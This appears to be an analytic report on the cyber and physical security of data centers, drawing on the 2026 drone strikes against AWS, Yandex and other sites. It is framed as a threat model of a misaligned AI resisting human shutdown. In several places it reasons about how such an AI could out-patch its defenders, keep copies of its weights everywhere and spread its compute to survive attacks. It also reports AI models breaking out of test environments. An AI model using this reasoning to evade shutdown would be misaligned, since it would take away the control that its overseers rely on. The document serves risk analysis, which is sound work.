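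Defenders can avoid the race to find and patch flaws by removing code that attackers can reach. Anthropic used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for needlessly exposed features and found almost 500 problems. After one report, the developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely, put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who had not logged in, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. This made any unknown flaws in that code much harder to exploit, without anyone having to find them. In Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026), the researcher Halvar Flake calls this the one approach that reliably works. Operators still have to install the new version, but only once rather than once for each flaw.

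### The equipment inside a data center

Websites are easier to update than much of the equipment in a data center, including its firmware, the software built into each device. Most servers contain a small management processor that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely. In June 2025 CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited a flaw in widely used firmware for these processors. An attacker who controls one of them might be able to damage a server so badly that the owner has to replace parts.

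That would make the damage from a hack last much longer than usual. An operator can often recover from an ordinary intrusion in days by reinstalling software, because the hardware still works. If an attack instead ruined 10% of a company's servers and replacements took six months, the company would lose 5% of a year's computing. Patching firmware is also slow, since the firmware company, the server maker and the operator may all have to act, and the operator usually has to restart the machine.

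Hackers have already attacked power controls, striking at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025. According to Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, they damaged control equipment and cut off the grid operator's remote communication with the sites. At a large heat and power plant, automatic security software blocked a program meant to erase the plant's data. The hackers aimed at destruction, but neither the farms nor the plant lost any output. A similar attack on a data center's cooling could do more harm, because modern AI racks overheat quickly.

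Only a few organizations can use the strongest AI models freely on such systems. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants who want to test power grids and telecom networks, because a careless test could cause an outage. Few results from this work have been published, and even fewer from work on cooling and building controls. The controlled tests on industrial networks are better evidence of what AI monitoring could do there than of what operators use now.

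AI is finding many more flaws in network equipment. During Glasswing, the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks issued a release with over five times its usual number of patches. These help only customers who install them, and Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of their networks, taking a median of 32 days. Five times as many patches could easily add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

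Automatic response works best against floods of hostile traffic, in which thousands of hijacked devices overwhelm a site with requests. Cloudflare reported that in late 2025 its systems stopped a 35-second flood of 31.4 terabits a second. No person could have studied the traffic and responded in time. These defenses rely mainly on statistical patterns and fixed rules, so removing the newest AI models would change little. A flood also causes only a limited loss of compute time. It can cut customers off from a chatbot, but a training run sends most of its traffic over internal networks and would probably continue.

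### How secure are the AI laboratories?

RAND's five security levels, which it set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024, rank protection by the attackers it should stop from stealing a model:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Organized criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations |
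| 5 | The most capable states, in operations they treat as a top priority |

In 2024, RAND thought that no laboratory could yet reach the fifth level and that any laboratory would need government help to do so. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a standard that it expected to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, so it reaches about the third level at best.

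Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun to replace outside software with versions it writes itself with Claude's help, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that after the company's models broke out of test environments in summer 2026, it also assigned 150 product engineers to security, blocked outgoing traffic on computing clusters by default, shut down old services and cut the number of accounts with access to its models.

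It is hard to say what security level these measures reach. The 18,000 fixes are impressive, but they also mean that one of the most security-conscious AI companies had been running with 18,000 problems. Nobody can work out the level from a list of measures, because it depends on whether a particular kind of attacker would fail. Only a serious attempt to break in would test that, and a company has good reasons to keep the results private.

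RAND's levels are about theft, but removing neglected accounts and old services also helps against sabotage, because a saboteur could use them too. Blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder to carry a stolen model away but doesn't stop someone from switching off the cooling. It could also make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself elsewhere, which would help people keep the option of an authorized shutdown.

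### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Optimists argue that defenders can search their code for flaws before attackers do, and that AI companies can give defenders abilities that nobody else gets. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multistage hacking challenges five times each. The ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under the settings for approved security testers, the model completed 34.

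That head start is temporary. Mathur reports that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind American ones, and that some Chinese companies publish models that anyone can run, with safeguards that users can remove. Defenders can easily repair a website in six months, but a cooling controller that its owner updates once a year may still be unpatched by then.

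Pessimists start from the fact that attacks have become easier. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic warned that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can now create threats that were impossible a year earlier. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* notes that Google has confirmed that attackers used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. An attacker also needs only one unpatched machine, and many machines remained unpatched in the WordPress and PHP cases.

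Incident data can't settle the argument yet. Of the 442 vulnerabilities VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very dangerous, but the count would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. It also includes only attacks that someone noticed. Anthropic's misuse report is similarly hard to interpret because almost none of its cases involved the company's newest models. The safeguards may have worked, or the most careful users may have escaped notice or chosen another company's model. Victims often don't report attacks, and those who do may not know whether the attacker used AI.

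AI seems to favor whoever can install a fix fastest, so the evidence fits neither view very well. A large company that writes its own software and updates it automatically has probably gained from the events of 2026. A hospital with old equipment has probably lost, because attacks are cheaper to launch and it has more patches than it can handle. An AI data center is between the two, since its servers run modern, closely managed software but the building relies on industrial equipment that is slow to update.

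Slow patching of grids, hospitals and government networks raises p, a misaligned AI's chance of success if it attacks. The delays of 2026 came largely from overworked volunteers, committees, release dates and owners who didn't know what they were running. An AI that managed its own servers could check a flaw, write the patch and install it without waiting for any of them, so it could probably close the holes that people might use against it faster than human defenders have closed theirs. It would still have to restart machines and, for much of the firmware and industrial equipment, get a fix from the manufacturer or replace the device. If the manufacturers refused, those parts might remain open to attack long after the AI had repaired the rest.

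## What happened to the data centers struck in 2026

In 2026 armed forces struck data centers in two wars. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Persian Gulf in March, Russia attacked data centers in Kyiv in September, and Ukraine attacked Russian ones in October. The results are the best evidence so far of how much computing a physical attack can disable, and for how long.

Published counts are incomplete. A CNN report carried by the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News found that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers around the Gulf by August. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) puts the number attacked in Russia in October at about five. With at least two more in Kyiv, the total is roughly a dozen. This total depends on what counts as an attack. One drone damaged a data center by landing near it, Iran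 attacked Amazon in Bahrain more than once, and one of the Russian sites was still under construction.

### Two of three zones in the Gulf

In the first days of March, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down near one in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, all meant to keep out intruders.

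The two Emirati data centers were in different availability zones, and the region has only three. The zones can take over each other's work only while most of them survive. Suppose a bank's website needs 100 servers and the bank rents 50 in each zone. If one zone fails, the bank still has 100 servers in the other two. If two fail, it has 50 servers for the same number of customers. It could try to rent more in the surviving zone, but so would everyone else who had lost servers.

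Stored data has a similar problem. Some databases keep a copy of each record in all three zones and accept a change only when at least two copies agree, so that one faulty copy can't corrupt the record. If two zones are lost, the database can no longer record new payments or orders, even if the last copy is intact.

This design protects well against accidents. If each zone has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that two or more fail in that year is about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply to an army that can attack several zones at once, because the failures would no longer be independent.

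Core AWS services for computing, storage and databases failed across the Emirates. Several large banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery platform Careem reported outages, according to Christian. AWS advised its customers to restart in other regions from remote backups, but some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally do so because they had to keep their data inside the country.

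The damage was mostly local. Christian also describes global disruption, but the affected companies he names all operate in the Gulf. Chan notes that faulty AWS software had previously caused much wider outages. Unlike a drone, which damages only one site, a software fault can spread to every region that runs the same program.

### From months of repairs to permanent loss

AWS immediately warned that recovery would be prolonged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On April 30, it said that full restoration in the UAE and Bahrain would take several months. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that 31 services were still disrupted that week. Some customers' programs still worked normally, but AWS could not promise that they would continue to, and it had suspended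 billing, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*.

AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. After the first failure, AWS began advising customers to leave, and most had moved before the second, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers in the Emirates had no such gap between failures in which to move.

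On September 15, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the two Emirati zones that drones had struck. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026), AWS was still working on the other struck zone, a third Emirati zone that no drone had directly hit, and the systems that all three share. AWS promised updates on the Emirates in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

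Repairs lasting more than six months may reflect the war as much as the damage. After an attack on July 21, the Iranian government said it had struck Amazon again, according to *Datová centra pod íránskou palbou*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz. Few companies would hurry to install expensive new servers within range of the same weapons. AWS could also serve many customers from other regions in the meantime. The repair times are therefore a poor guide to how fast an owner could rebuild if it had no other data centers to use.

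### A destroyed site in Kyiv

On September 23, a Russian strike destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web hosting company. The strike affected only about one in 20 customers. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over from its Ukrainian equipment. He said it had in effect doubled its computing capacity in preparation for such an attack.

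AWS's customers in the Emirates lost far more than MiroHost's did, even though AWS lost a smaller share of its capacity there. MiroHost kept its backup in other countries, so one campaign against Ukraine was unlikely to reach both copies. Olshansky doubts that physical protection would have saved the building, since no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb or missile and he considers it impractical to build deep underground.

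The one-in-20 figure comes from a company with an interest in appearing reliable, but it has some outside support. The Ukrainian blogger Sergey Petrenko reported in Computer Review that an account he knew of at MiroHost had no noticeable trouble when the data center was lost.

Petrenko also used internet monitoring data to measure the wider effect of the Kyiv strikes. Twenty-eight networks had disappeared from the internet's routing tables, which direct traffic, by September 24. They accounted for about 1.7% of Ukraine's blocks of internet addresses and 3.7% of Kyiv's. Three days later the missing shares had fallen to 0.7% and 1.3%. Traffic between Ukrainian users and Google did not change, even though the strikes had apparently damaged the equipment of the country's main internet exchange. The main cables run underground, and the network has many other routes.

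The popular banking app Monobank kept working even though its bank's network vanished from the tables. Two streaming companies did have trouble, which Petrenko attributes to the high cost of keeping a second copy of a service like theirs. Other strikes that week cut off about 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026).

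Petrenko advises treating a same-city backup site as a backup only under certain conditions. The same could be said of AWS's zones in the Gulf.

MiroHost's method suits websites, which need little computing and run almost anywhere. It would be much more expensive for a company like OpenAI. A full spare for the Abilene campus would require a second $32 billion campus, with its own city-sized electricity supply, that would sit idle unless someone attacked the first.

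### Yandex loses three sites in four days

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, saw this as a search for other ways to win after battlefield setbacks, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). Ukraine struck back on October 8, about two weeks after the loss of MiroHost's site. According to an article republished in Armenian by mitk.am, a senior official familiar with the operation said Ukrainians wanted to show Russia that both sides could carry out such attacks.

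The targets belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi service, a payment system and a cloud that had about 64,000 customers by mid-2026. The first strike hit a site in Sasovo. The next day drones hit a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga with more than 3,800 racks and put several of its modules (separate sections of the data center) completely out of operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. On October 11 they hit a site in Vladimir. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down entirely.

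Yandex comes closest to a true experiment because its losses grew in steps. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that after the first strike, users had problems with email, documents and payments, but public monitors found no widespread outage of Yandex's main consumer services. After the third strike, Yandex put its cloud into emergency mode. People across Russia could not order taxis, pay in shops or read their email, and many banks, retailers and news sites that rented Yandex's computers also had outages.

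Yandex had practiced for the loss of one site by regularly switching off one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. If the six sites are equal and normally run at five-sixths of their capacity, losing one leaves exactly enough capacity for all the work, but losing two and a half leaves enough for only 70%. The 30% that can't run includes parts that other services depend on.

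(Some Russian accounts give Yandex five large data centers instead of six, which would make the loss worse.)

### How Yandex recovered

Key services returned only toward the end of October, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that Yandex says usually takes months. They also rebuilt racks of storage drives and pieced together damaged files. Disk, Yandex's file-storage service, had kept copies of each file at different sites. By November 30, Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the data on Disk and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

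Cloud customers did slightly worse because many had to arrange their own backups. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that 2.84% of their data could not be recovered. Yandex blamed the loss on damage to its equipment and the customers' lack of backups. Customers who had used its automatic backups lost nothing, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026), and Yandex now turns backups on by default.

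A service can be restored much faster than the computers that ran it. Yandex kept some services running with fewer features and moved some customers to rival clouds. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Others in the industry thought it nearly impossible to get large numbers of servers before the end of 2026, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Western sanctions force Russian companies to buy much of this equipment through intermediaries, so their position is a little like that of an AI under a partial boycott.

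Yandex replaced a lost zone in about two weeks despite being under sanctions, while AWS had not finished repairs in the Emirates after six months. Yandex probably had more reason to hurry, since its main market was in the country under attack. The two repairs are not equivalent, because Yandex's new zone offered only some of the usual services at first.

### The supercomputers

The Yandex strikes also hit machines built for AI. All three of the company's supercomputers, which it uses to train language models, were at Sasovo and Vladimir. In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the machines use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia could not easily replace.

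On October 26, Yandex said the supercomputers were undamaged and that it had already moved them to safer places. They were not yet running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

If both accounts are right, the strikes may have stopped all of the AI chips without destroying any. Two of the machines had been off for 18 days by then and the third for 15, so Yandex had lost 4–5% of a year's supercomputing. If they stayed off until the end of December, the loss would rise to about 22–23%. Protecting only the chips would have done little to reduce these losses.

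Yandex could move its machines because there were not many of them. Its three supercomputers used A100 chips, which date from 2020, and had a combined measured speed of about 50 petaflops (50 million billion calculations a second). The owner of a one-gigawatt campus could in principle truck its racks away, but would need another site with a gigawatt of power and the pipes to cool them. The whole Kaluga site, one of the largest in Russia, has only a sixteenth of that capacity.

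### Was Sberbank better protected?

On October 14, drones hit a data center in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI. The bank confirmed the attack and said all its services were working normally. Some Russian commentators concluded that Sberbank protected its sites better than Yandex did, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The military blogger Alexander Kots called it a great example of what an owner can do.

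A simpler explanation is that the Balakovo data center was unfinished. Sberbank planned to put Russia's largest supercomputer there, but not until 2027. The bank also has two older data centers in and near Moscow, according to CNews, a Russian technology site. Its main banking systems run on servers elsewhere, the regional outlet Yuzhny Federalny reports, so customers would have noticed little even if the drones had destroyed the building. The 82 megawatts often quoted after the strike is the site's planned capacity, and losing part of it would delay future computing more than it would reduce the present supply.

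The Ukrainian report *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (h.ua, 2026) describes the Balakovo data center as already partly in use. But the lack of disruption is still very weak evidence of good protection. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the site was well protected. They put the chance of no visible disruption at 95% if it was, and at 90% if it wasn't, because so little was running there. Hearing that services were normal should then raise their estimate to only 51%.

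Neither side has published how many drones reached the site or how much damage each one did, which would be better evidence. Yuzhny Federalny put the possible damage at 25 billion rubles (about $300 million). The basis for that estimate is unclear, but if it is even roughly right, the protection did not work very well.

VK, another large Russian internet company, also reported normal service after a drone hit one of its data centers on the night of October 18. VK's cloud has four zones in Russia and two in Kazakhstan, so either spare capacity or minor damage could explain this without any special protection.

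### Who reports the damage

Most of these facts come from sources with something to gain from them. Yandex first described the Sasovo strike as a power problem and did not mention drones. Three days later it changed its user agreement so that it would not be liable for the effects of drone and missile attacks. Yandex also blamed the remaining data loss partly on customers without backups, which serves its interests but may well be true.

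Sberbank had reason to sound confident. A decree from August 2026 lets the Russian state take over the running of poorly protected facilities, so no owner would want to admit that a drone got through easily. State television's website, Vesti, called the Balakovo strike an attempted attack even while quoting the bank's confirmation. Fire Point, a Ukrainian company that sells drones and missiles, had a commercial interest in publicizing the hit and publicly boasted of it.

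Admissions that hurt the company making them are more reliable. AWS and Yandex both had commercial reasons not to announce that they had permanently lost customers' data. The monitoring data from Kyiv is also fairly trustworthy because outsiders collected it, but it shows only whether a network is reachable, not how many servers are still working. The cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov said in mid-October that nobody really knew how much damage Yandex had suffered, and no independent inspection has since settled the question.

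### Estimates of lost compute-time

| Case | Capacity lost | Effect on users | Time to recover | Spare capacity beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Emirates | At least two of three zones | Banks, payments and ride-hailing disrupted | Unfinished after six months | Enough to lose one zone |
| AWS, Bahrain | One zone, then the whole region | Most customers had moved out in time | No date given | Enough to lose one zone |
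| MiroHost | The Kyiv site | About one customer in 20 affected | Unknown for the site | A full second set abroad |
| Yandex | Two of six sites and part of a third | Taxis, payments, shops and email disrupted | About three weeks for key services, perhaps six months for equipment | Enough to lose one site |
| Sberbank | Unknown | None, according to the bank | Unknown | Two other data centers |

AWS and Yandex don't publish the capacity of every site, so any estimate has to assume that zones or sites are the same size. On that assumption, the Emirates region lost two-thirds of its computing for about six and a half months up to AWS's September statement:

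2/3 × 6.5/12 = 0.36

That is 36% of a year's computing for the region. This figure is too high if AWS had brought some machines back without announcing it, and too low if the third zone was also partly out of service.

If a third of the Bahrain region's capacity was out from the start of March to mid-April, and all of it after that, the region had lost 46% of a year's computing by mid-September. The loss would reach 75% if no capacity returns before the end of December.

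Losing two and a half of its six sites disables 42% of Yandex's capacity. If all of that capacity stayed off for six months, Yandex would lose 21% of a year's computing. A steady recovery over that period would halve the loss to about 10%. If all the capacity had returned with the key services after three weeks, the loss would be only 2%, but Yandex was still moving capacity between sites at the start of December. A loss near 10% seems most likely. This is close to the invented example at the start, in which a company lost 30% of its capacity for six months and recovered gradually.

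Lost compute-time ignores whether machines were idle, so it exaggerates the harm to an owner, such as MiroHost, that keeps a lot of capacity in reserve. If the Kyiv site held half the company's total capacity and stays out for a year, MiroHost loses 50% of a year's computing, more than the Emirates region had lost by September, but that half was, in effect, spare capacity. The measure would accurately describe the losses of an AI that used every available chip, because it would have no reserve.

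The cooling failure that stopped CME's trading caused a loss of 0.11% of a year. The losses in the Gulf and Kyiv are hundreds of times larger, and Yandex's is probably about 90 times larger, or about 20 times on the most optimistic estimate.

The Gulf losses are much smaller as a share of AWS's total computing, which is spread across 39 regions. If the regions were all the same size, the losses up to mid-September would be about 2% of a year of AWS's computing. The true share is probably lower because some of the American regions are very large. A threat to bomb every data center in two small countries would therefore be serious for an AI confined to them but close to trivial for one spread across AWS. To take away as large a share of the more widely spread AI's computing as the Bahrain region lost, people would have to attack dozens of places, many of them in countries that would object.

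### From cloud sites to AI sites

Most of the data centers struck in 2026 were ordinary cloud facilities, where the worst losses were of records and of connections between businesses. Permanent data loss like that at AWS and Yandex would hardly matter to a misaligned AI, because a trained model's files are tiny compared with everything stored in a cloud region and the AI could easily keep copies in many places. Losing the chips would matter much more, but the cases offer little evidence about that, since the only AI machines known to have been at the Yandex sites reportedly survived.

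The attackers also had different aims from people fighting an AI. Russia and Ukraine were trying to disrupt each other's economies, and Iran was punishing countries that hosted American forces. People fighting an AI would instead be trying to keep a particular set of computers off for as long as possible, and they could strike a site again whenever its owner repaired it. A longer campaign would probably do more damage than any of these strikes did. Air defenses did not prevent the 2026 strikes. On the night of the Balakovo attack, Russia reported shooting down 902 drones, but others still reached a site some 650–700 kilometers from the Ukrainian border.

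Ukraine's response suggests that governments will strike data centers in retaliation even when civilians depend on them. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the British defense think tank RUSI, warned that such strikes probably break international humanitarian law, but they happened anyway. However, Ukraine's strikes disrupted Russian taxis and shops, whereas people who bombed an AI's data centers would often be cutting off services they use themselves.

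No published account describes an AI running the defenses at any of these sites, so there is no direct evidence of how much one would have helped. An AI could have moved customers out of the Emirates' failing zones faster, found which copies of Yandex's files had survived, and planned the new zone. Much of that work took people days or weeks. It could not have done much about the fires, the water or the wait for new servers, which account for most of the lost compute-time in the Gulf.

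## Physical protection at working sites: guards, robots, barriers and counter-drone systems

AWS's Gulf data centers had guards, fences and cameras to keep people out, but the drones flew over them. Most data centers have similar protection. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards focus on limiting physical access. Operators had little reason to go further because physical attacks were rare. According to the trade magazine Mission Critical, there were only five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft at data centers between 2006 and 2016.

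Operators rarely publish what they install, so the second column of this table is only a rough guide, based mainly on statements by consultants, officials and suppliers.

| Measure | Use at data centers in late 2026 | What the machine decides | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge readers, double-door lobbies, locked cages | Common | Whether a badge opens a door | Who gets a badge, and for which doors |
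| AI analysis of camera images | Spreading | Which images to show a guard | Whether there is a threat and what to do |
| Patrol robots and drones | Spreading, from a small base | The route and what to report | Whether to send guards or call the police |
| Anti-drone nets and screens | Spreading in Russia | Nothing | Where to put them |
| Radar and radio sensors that detect drones | On sale, but their use is hard to gauge | Whether an object is probably a drone | Whether it is a threat |
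| Lasers that shoot down drones | On trial by the US military | How to keep the beam on the target | Whether to fire |
| Interceptor drones that launch themselves | Only announced | When to launch and how to reach the target | When to arm the system |

### Doors, cameras and patrol robots

Kleyman (2026) lists the usual measures as fences, guards, cameras, badges, entry logs, mantraps and cages. A mantrap is a small lobby with two doors, only one of which opens at a time, so nobody can follow a colleague in. A cage is a locked enclosure around one customer's servers.

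Barriers mostly give guards time to respond. Suppose the fences and doors at a site would delay an intruder for eight minutes, and guards need five minutes to arrive after an alarm. If a camera detects the intruder at the fence, the guards arrive with three minutes to spare. If nobody notices the intruder for the first five minutes, they arrive two minutes too late.

AI video analysis raises the alarm earlier. The software looks for people and vehicles in each image, tracks them between images, and alerts a guard if someone crosses a line or lingers where nobody should be. Older systems that react to any movement also raise alarms for rain and foxes. If each of 500 cameras raises one false alarm a day, the guards get one about every three minutes and soon stop checking them. If better software cuts that to one a month per camera, they get about 17 a day and can check them all.

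Patrol robots extend the guards' view. The security consultant John Bekisz described such robots to Jones, including autonomous vehicles and wheeled humanoids. The robots he described watch and patrol, so people still have to confront an intruder.

If an armed group attacked a data center, the local police would usually have to respond. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* warns that the nearest department may lack the staff, training or equipment for a serious incident, and that its officers may not know how important the building is. A robot that spots attackers two minutes sooner helps little if the nearest officer is 20 minutes away. Kroll's *Data Center Security*, a consultancy report, criticizes operators for judging their security by the devices they own instead of the results.

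### What concrete has done for Ukraine's power grid

A US military guide from January 2026 sums up passive protection as "Harden, Obscure, Perimeter", according to SlashGear's *Camo, Nets & More* (2026). To harden a site, the guide suggests concrete walls, stronger roofs, and overhead nets, cables or fishing line. An outer layer makes a weapon explode before it reaches anything valuable. Camouflage, decoys and temporary walls can obscure the site. Extending the perimeter means patrolling farther out, so that a small drone's operator has to launch it from beyond its range. Wider patrols would not have helped at Balakovo, which is hundreds of kilometers from the border.

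The obvious equipment to shield at a data center is outdoors. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that operators can build screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to block the view from above. The Yandex strikes apparently stopped the company's AI chips from running without damaging them, which suggests why shielding outdoor equipment matters.

The best evidence on barriers comes from Ukraine, which has built them around its electrical substations since Russia began attacking the grid in 2022. There are three levels:

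- The lightest consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages full of rocks), which stop flying fragments. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) reports that they protect 90 facilities.
- The second is a concrete structure around each large transformer, with a net or screen outside it to set off drones early.
- The heaviest is meant to survive missiles and, according to the news agency UNN, involves very large structures with many layers of concrete that cost billions of hryvnias (a billion is roughly $25 million).

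The light barriers protect against near misses. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Physical protection systems at energy facilities “performed effectively” on Friday* said equipment behind them survived when weapons landed at least 30 to 40 meters away. In 2023 Ukraine's prime minister, Denys Shmyhal, put their success rate at 80–90%, especially against stray drones and falling debris, according to Babel's *Concrete blocks and sandbags*.

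The concrete has survived direct attacks. In 112.ua's *Protection of Ukraine's energy system* (2025), the head of Ukraine's restoration agency said Russia had launched up to 20 Shaheds (long-range attack drones of Iranian design) a day at one substation, and that five or six hit on average. According to the agency head, they damaged the net but not the concrete, and the transformers survived. Shmyhal, by then energy minister, said in January 2026 that some structures had withstood as many as 20 Shahed hits, and that there had also been missile strikes. RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026) reports his figure of less than $3 million per structure, about the price of one missile for the American Patriot air defense system.

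Both officials were defending their own program, and neither said how many structures had failed. Two days before Shmyhal spoke, Ukraine had decided to declare an energy emergency. Russian strikes had forced power cuts in Kyiv, and some homes had been without heat for nearly a week. The concrete may have saved the transformers, but people still lost power because the grid has many other vulnerable parts.

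The attackers also adapt. The head of the restoration agency says Shaheds used to carry 40–50 kilograms of explosive and can now carry up to 90.

Building the shelters took years. The grid company told hromadske around October 2025 that workers must switch off a transformer before enclosing it, which cuts off customers (*Over half of Ukrenergo's facilities shielded from drone attacks*). Three months later, the restoration agency had finished its work at 22 of the company's substations and planned to protect another 120 facilities by March, according to NV's *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* reports that a $100 million kickback scheme diverted money meant for concrete bunkers. A data center owner could build much faster by putting up the concrete before installing the equipment.

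Cooling equipment is harder to enclose than a transformer. Ukraine moved some grid components underground, but only those that didn't need ventilation. A data center's outdoor coolers need a lot of airflow. Screens with gaps let air through, but also some of the blast.

The cost looks manageable. If a campus had 100 outdoor units (an invented number), sheltering them at $3 million each would cost $300 million, or about 1% of the $32 billion that Epoch AI expects the Abilene campus to cost. The halls would still have ordinary roofs.

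### From detection to interception

A counter-drone system has to detect, identify, track and stop a drone, often in very little time. A drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers three kilometers in a minute.

Radar is the usual detector for aircraft, but it has been less effective against drones because they are small and fly low (*Securing Critical Infrastructure from Drones*, gHale, 2026). Radio scanners detect the signals between a drone and its pilot, so they miss newer drones that send no such signals. Cameras can spot these drones, but only at short range and in clear weather. The better systems therefore combine several sensors, and AI can help work out whether a faint radar echo and a dot on a camera image are the same object.

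Identification is harder in a city. IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026) cites Jaz Banga, whose company sells drone defenses, as saying that more than 14,000 anonymous drone flights take place over New York City every month. Nearly all of them are presumably harmless. If software wrongly labeled 1% of them as threats, it would raise about 140 false alarms a month. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a guard's time, but shooting down a harmless drone could injure someone below.

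Tracking means measuring the drone's position again and again to predict where it will be. Machines do this much better than people.

The defender can then jam the drone's radio signals, send it false ones (spoofing), take over its controls, or destroy it with a gun, laser or another drone. Jamming is cheap because one transmitter can affect many drones, but it does nothing to a drone that steers by comparing its camera images with a stored map. Jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners, which worries American regulators, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026).

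### The arithmetic of a mass attack

Suppose 20 drones attack a data center and the defenses stop each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that none gets through is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

So the chance of no hits is about 12%, and on average two drones get through. If the defenses stop each drone with a probability of 99%, the chance of no hits rises to about 82%. The last few percentage points matter a great deal, as they do in finding software flaws. But the attacker can cancel this gain by sending more drones. Against 200 drones, a 99% defense again lets two through on average, and the chance of no hits falls to 13%.

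Real defenses may do much worse. The transformers at the Ukrainian substation survived because of the concrete. If five or six of the 20 drones hit, 70–75% missed or were stopped by air defenses. At that rate, the chance that none of the 20 gets through is well under 1%.

Interceptors and barriers multiply each other's protection. If interceptors stop 90% of drones and barriers absorb 80% of the rest, only 2% do any damage. The chance that a 20-drone attack does no damage is then 67%, compared with 12% for interceptors alone. If each damaging hit disables 5% of a site's capacity for three months, 20 hits on an undefended site would eliminate 25% of a year's computing. Interceptors alone would cut the expected loss to 2.5%, and adding barriers would cut it to 0.5%.

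These calculations assume that each drone is stopped or gets through independently of the others, which is often false. A jammer might stop every drone of nine types out of ten and have no effect on the tenth. It would also "stop 90% of drones", but in a raid with 20 identical drones it would stop either all of them or none. The owner would have a 90% chance of escaping unharmed and a 10% chance of taking 20 hits. An attacker who learns which type gets through can make 20 hits nearly certain. Using several unrelated ways to stop drones protects against this better than improving one of them.

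### What it costs to shoot back

Many published estimates of the price of a Shahed drone fall between $20,000 and $50,000. At $35,000 each, 20 of them cost $700,000. Stopping each with a $3 million Patriot missile would cost $60 million, about 86 times as much. Governments therefore prefer to save such interceptors for use against missiles, and their stocks are running short. The United States has used half to two-thirds of its missile interceptors since June 2025, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate reported on the web page of Defense Daily's *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma*.

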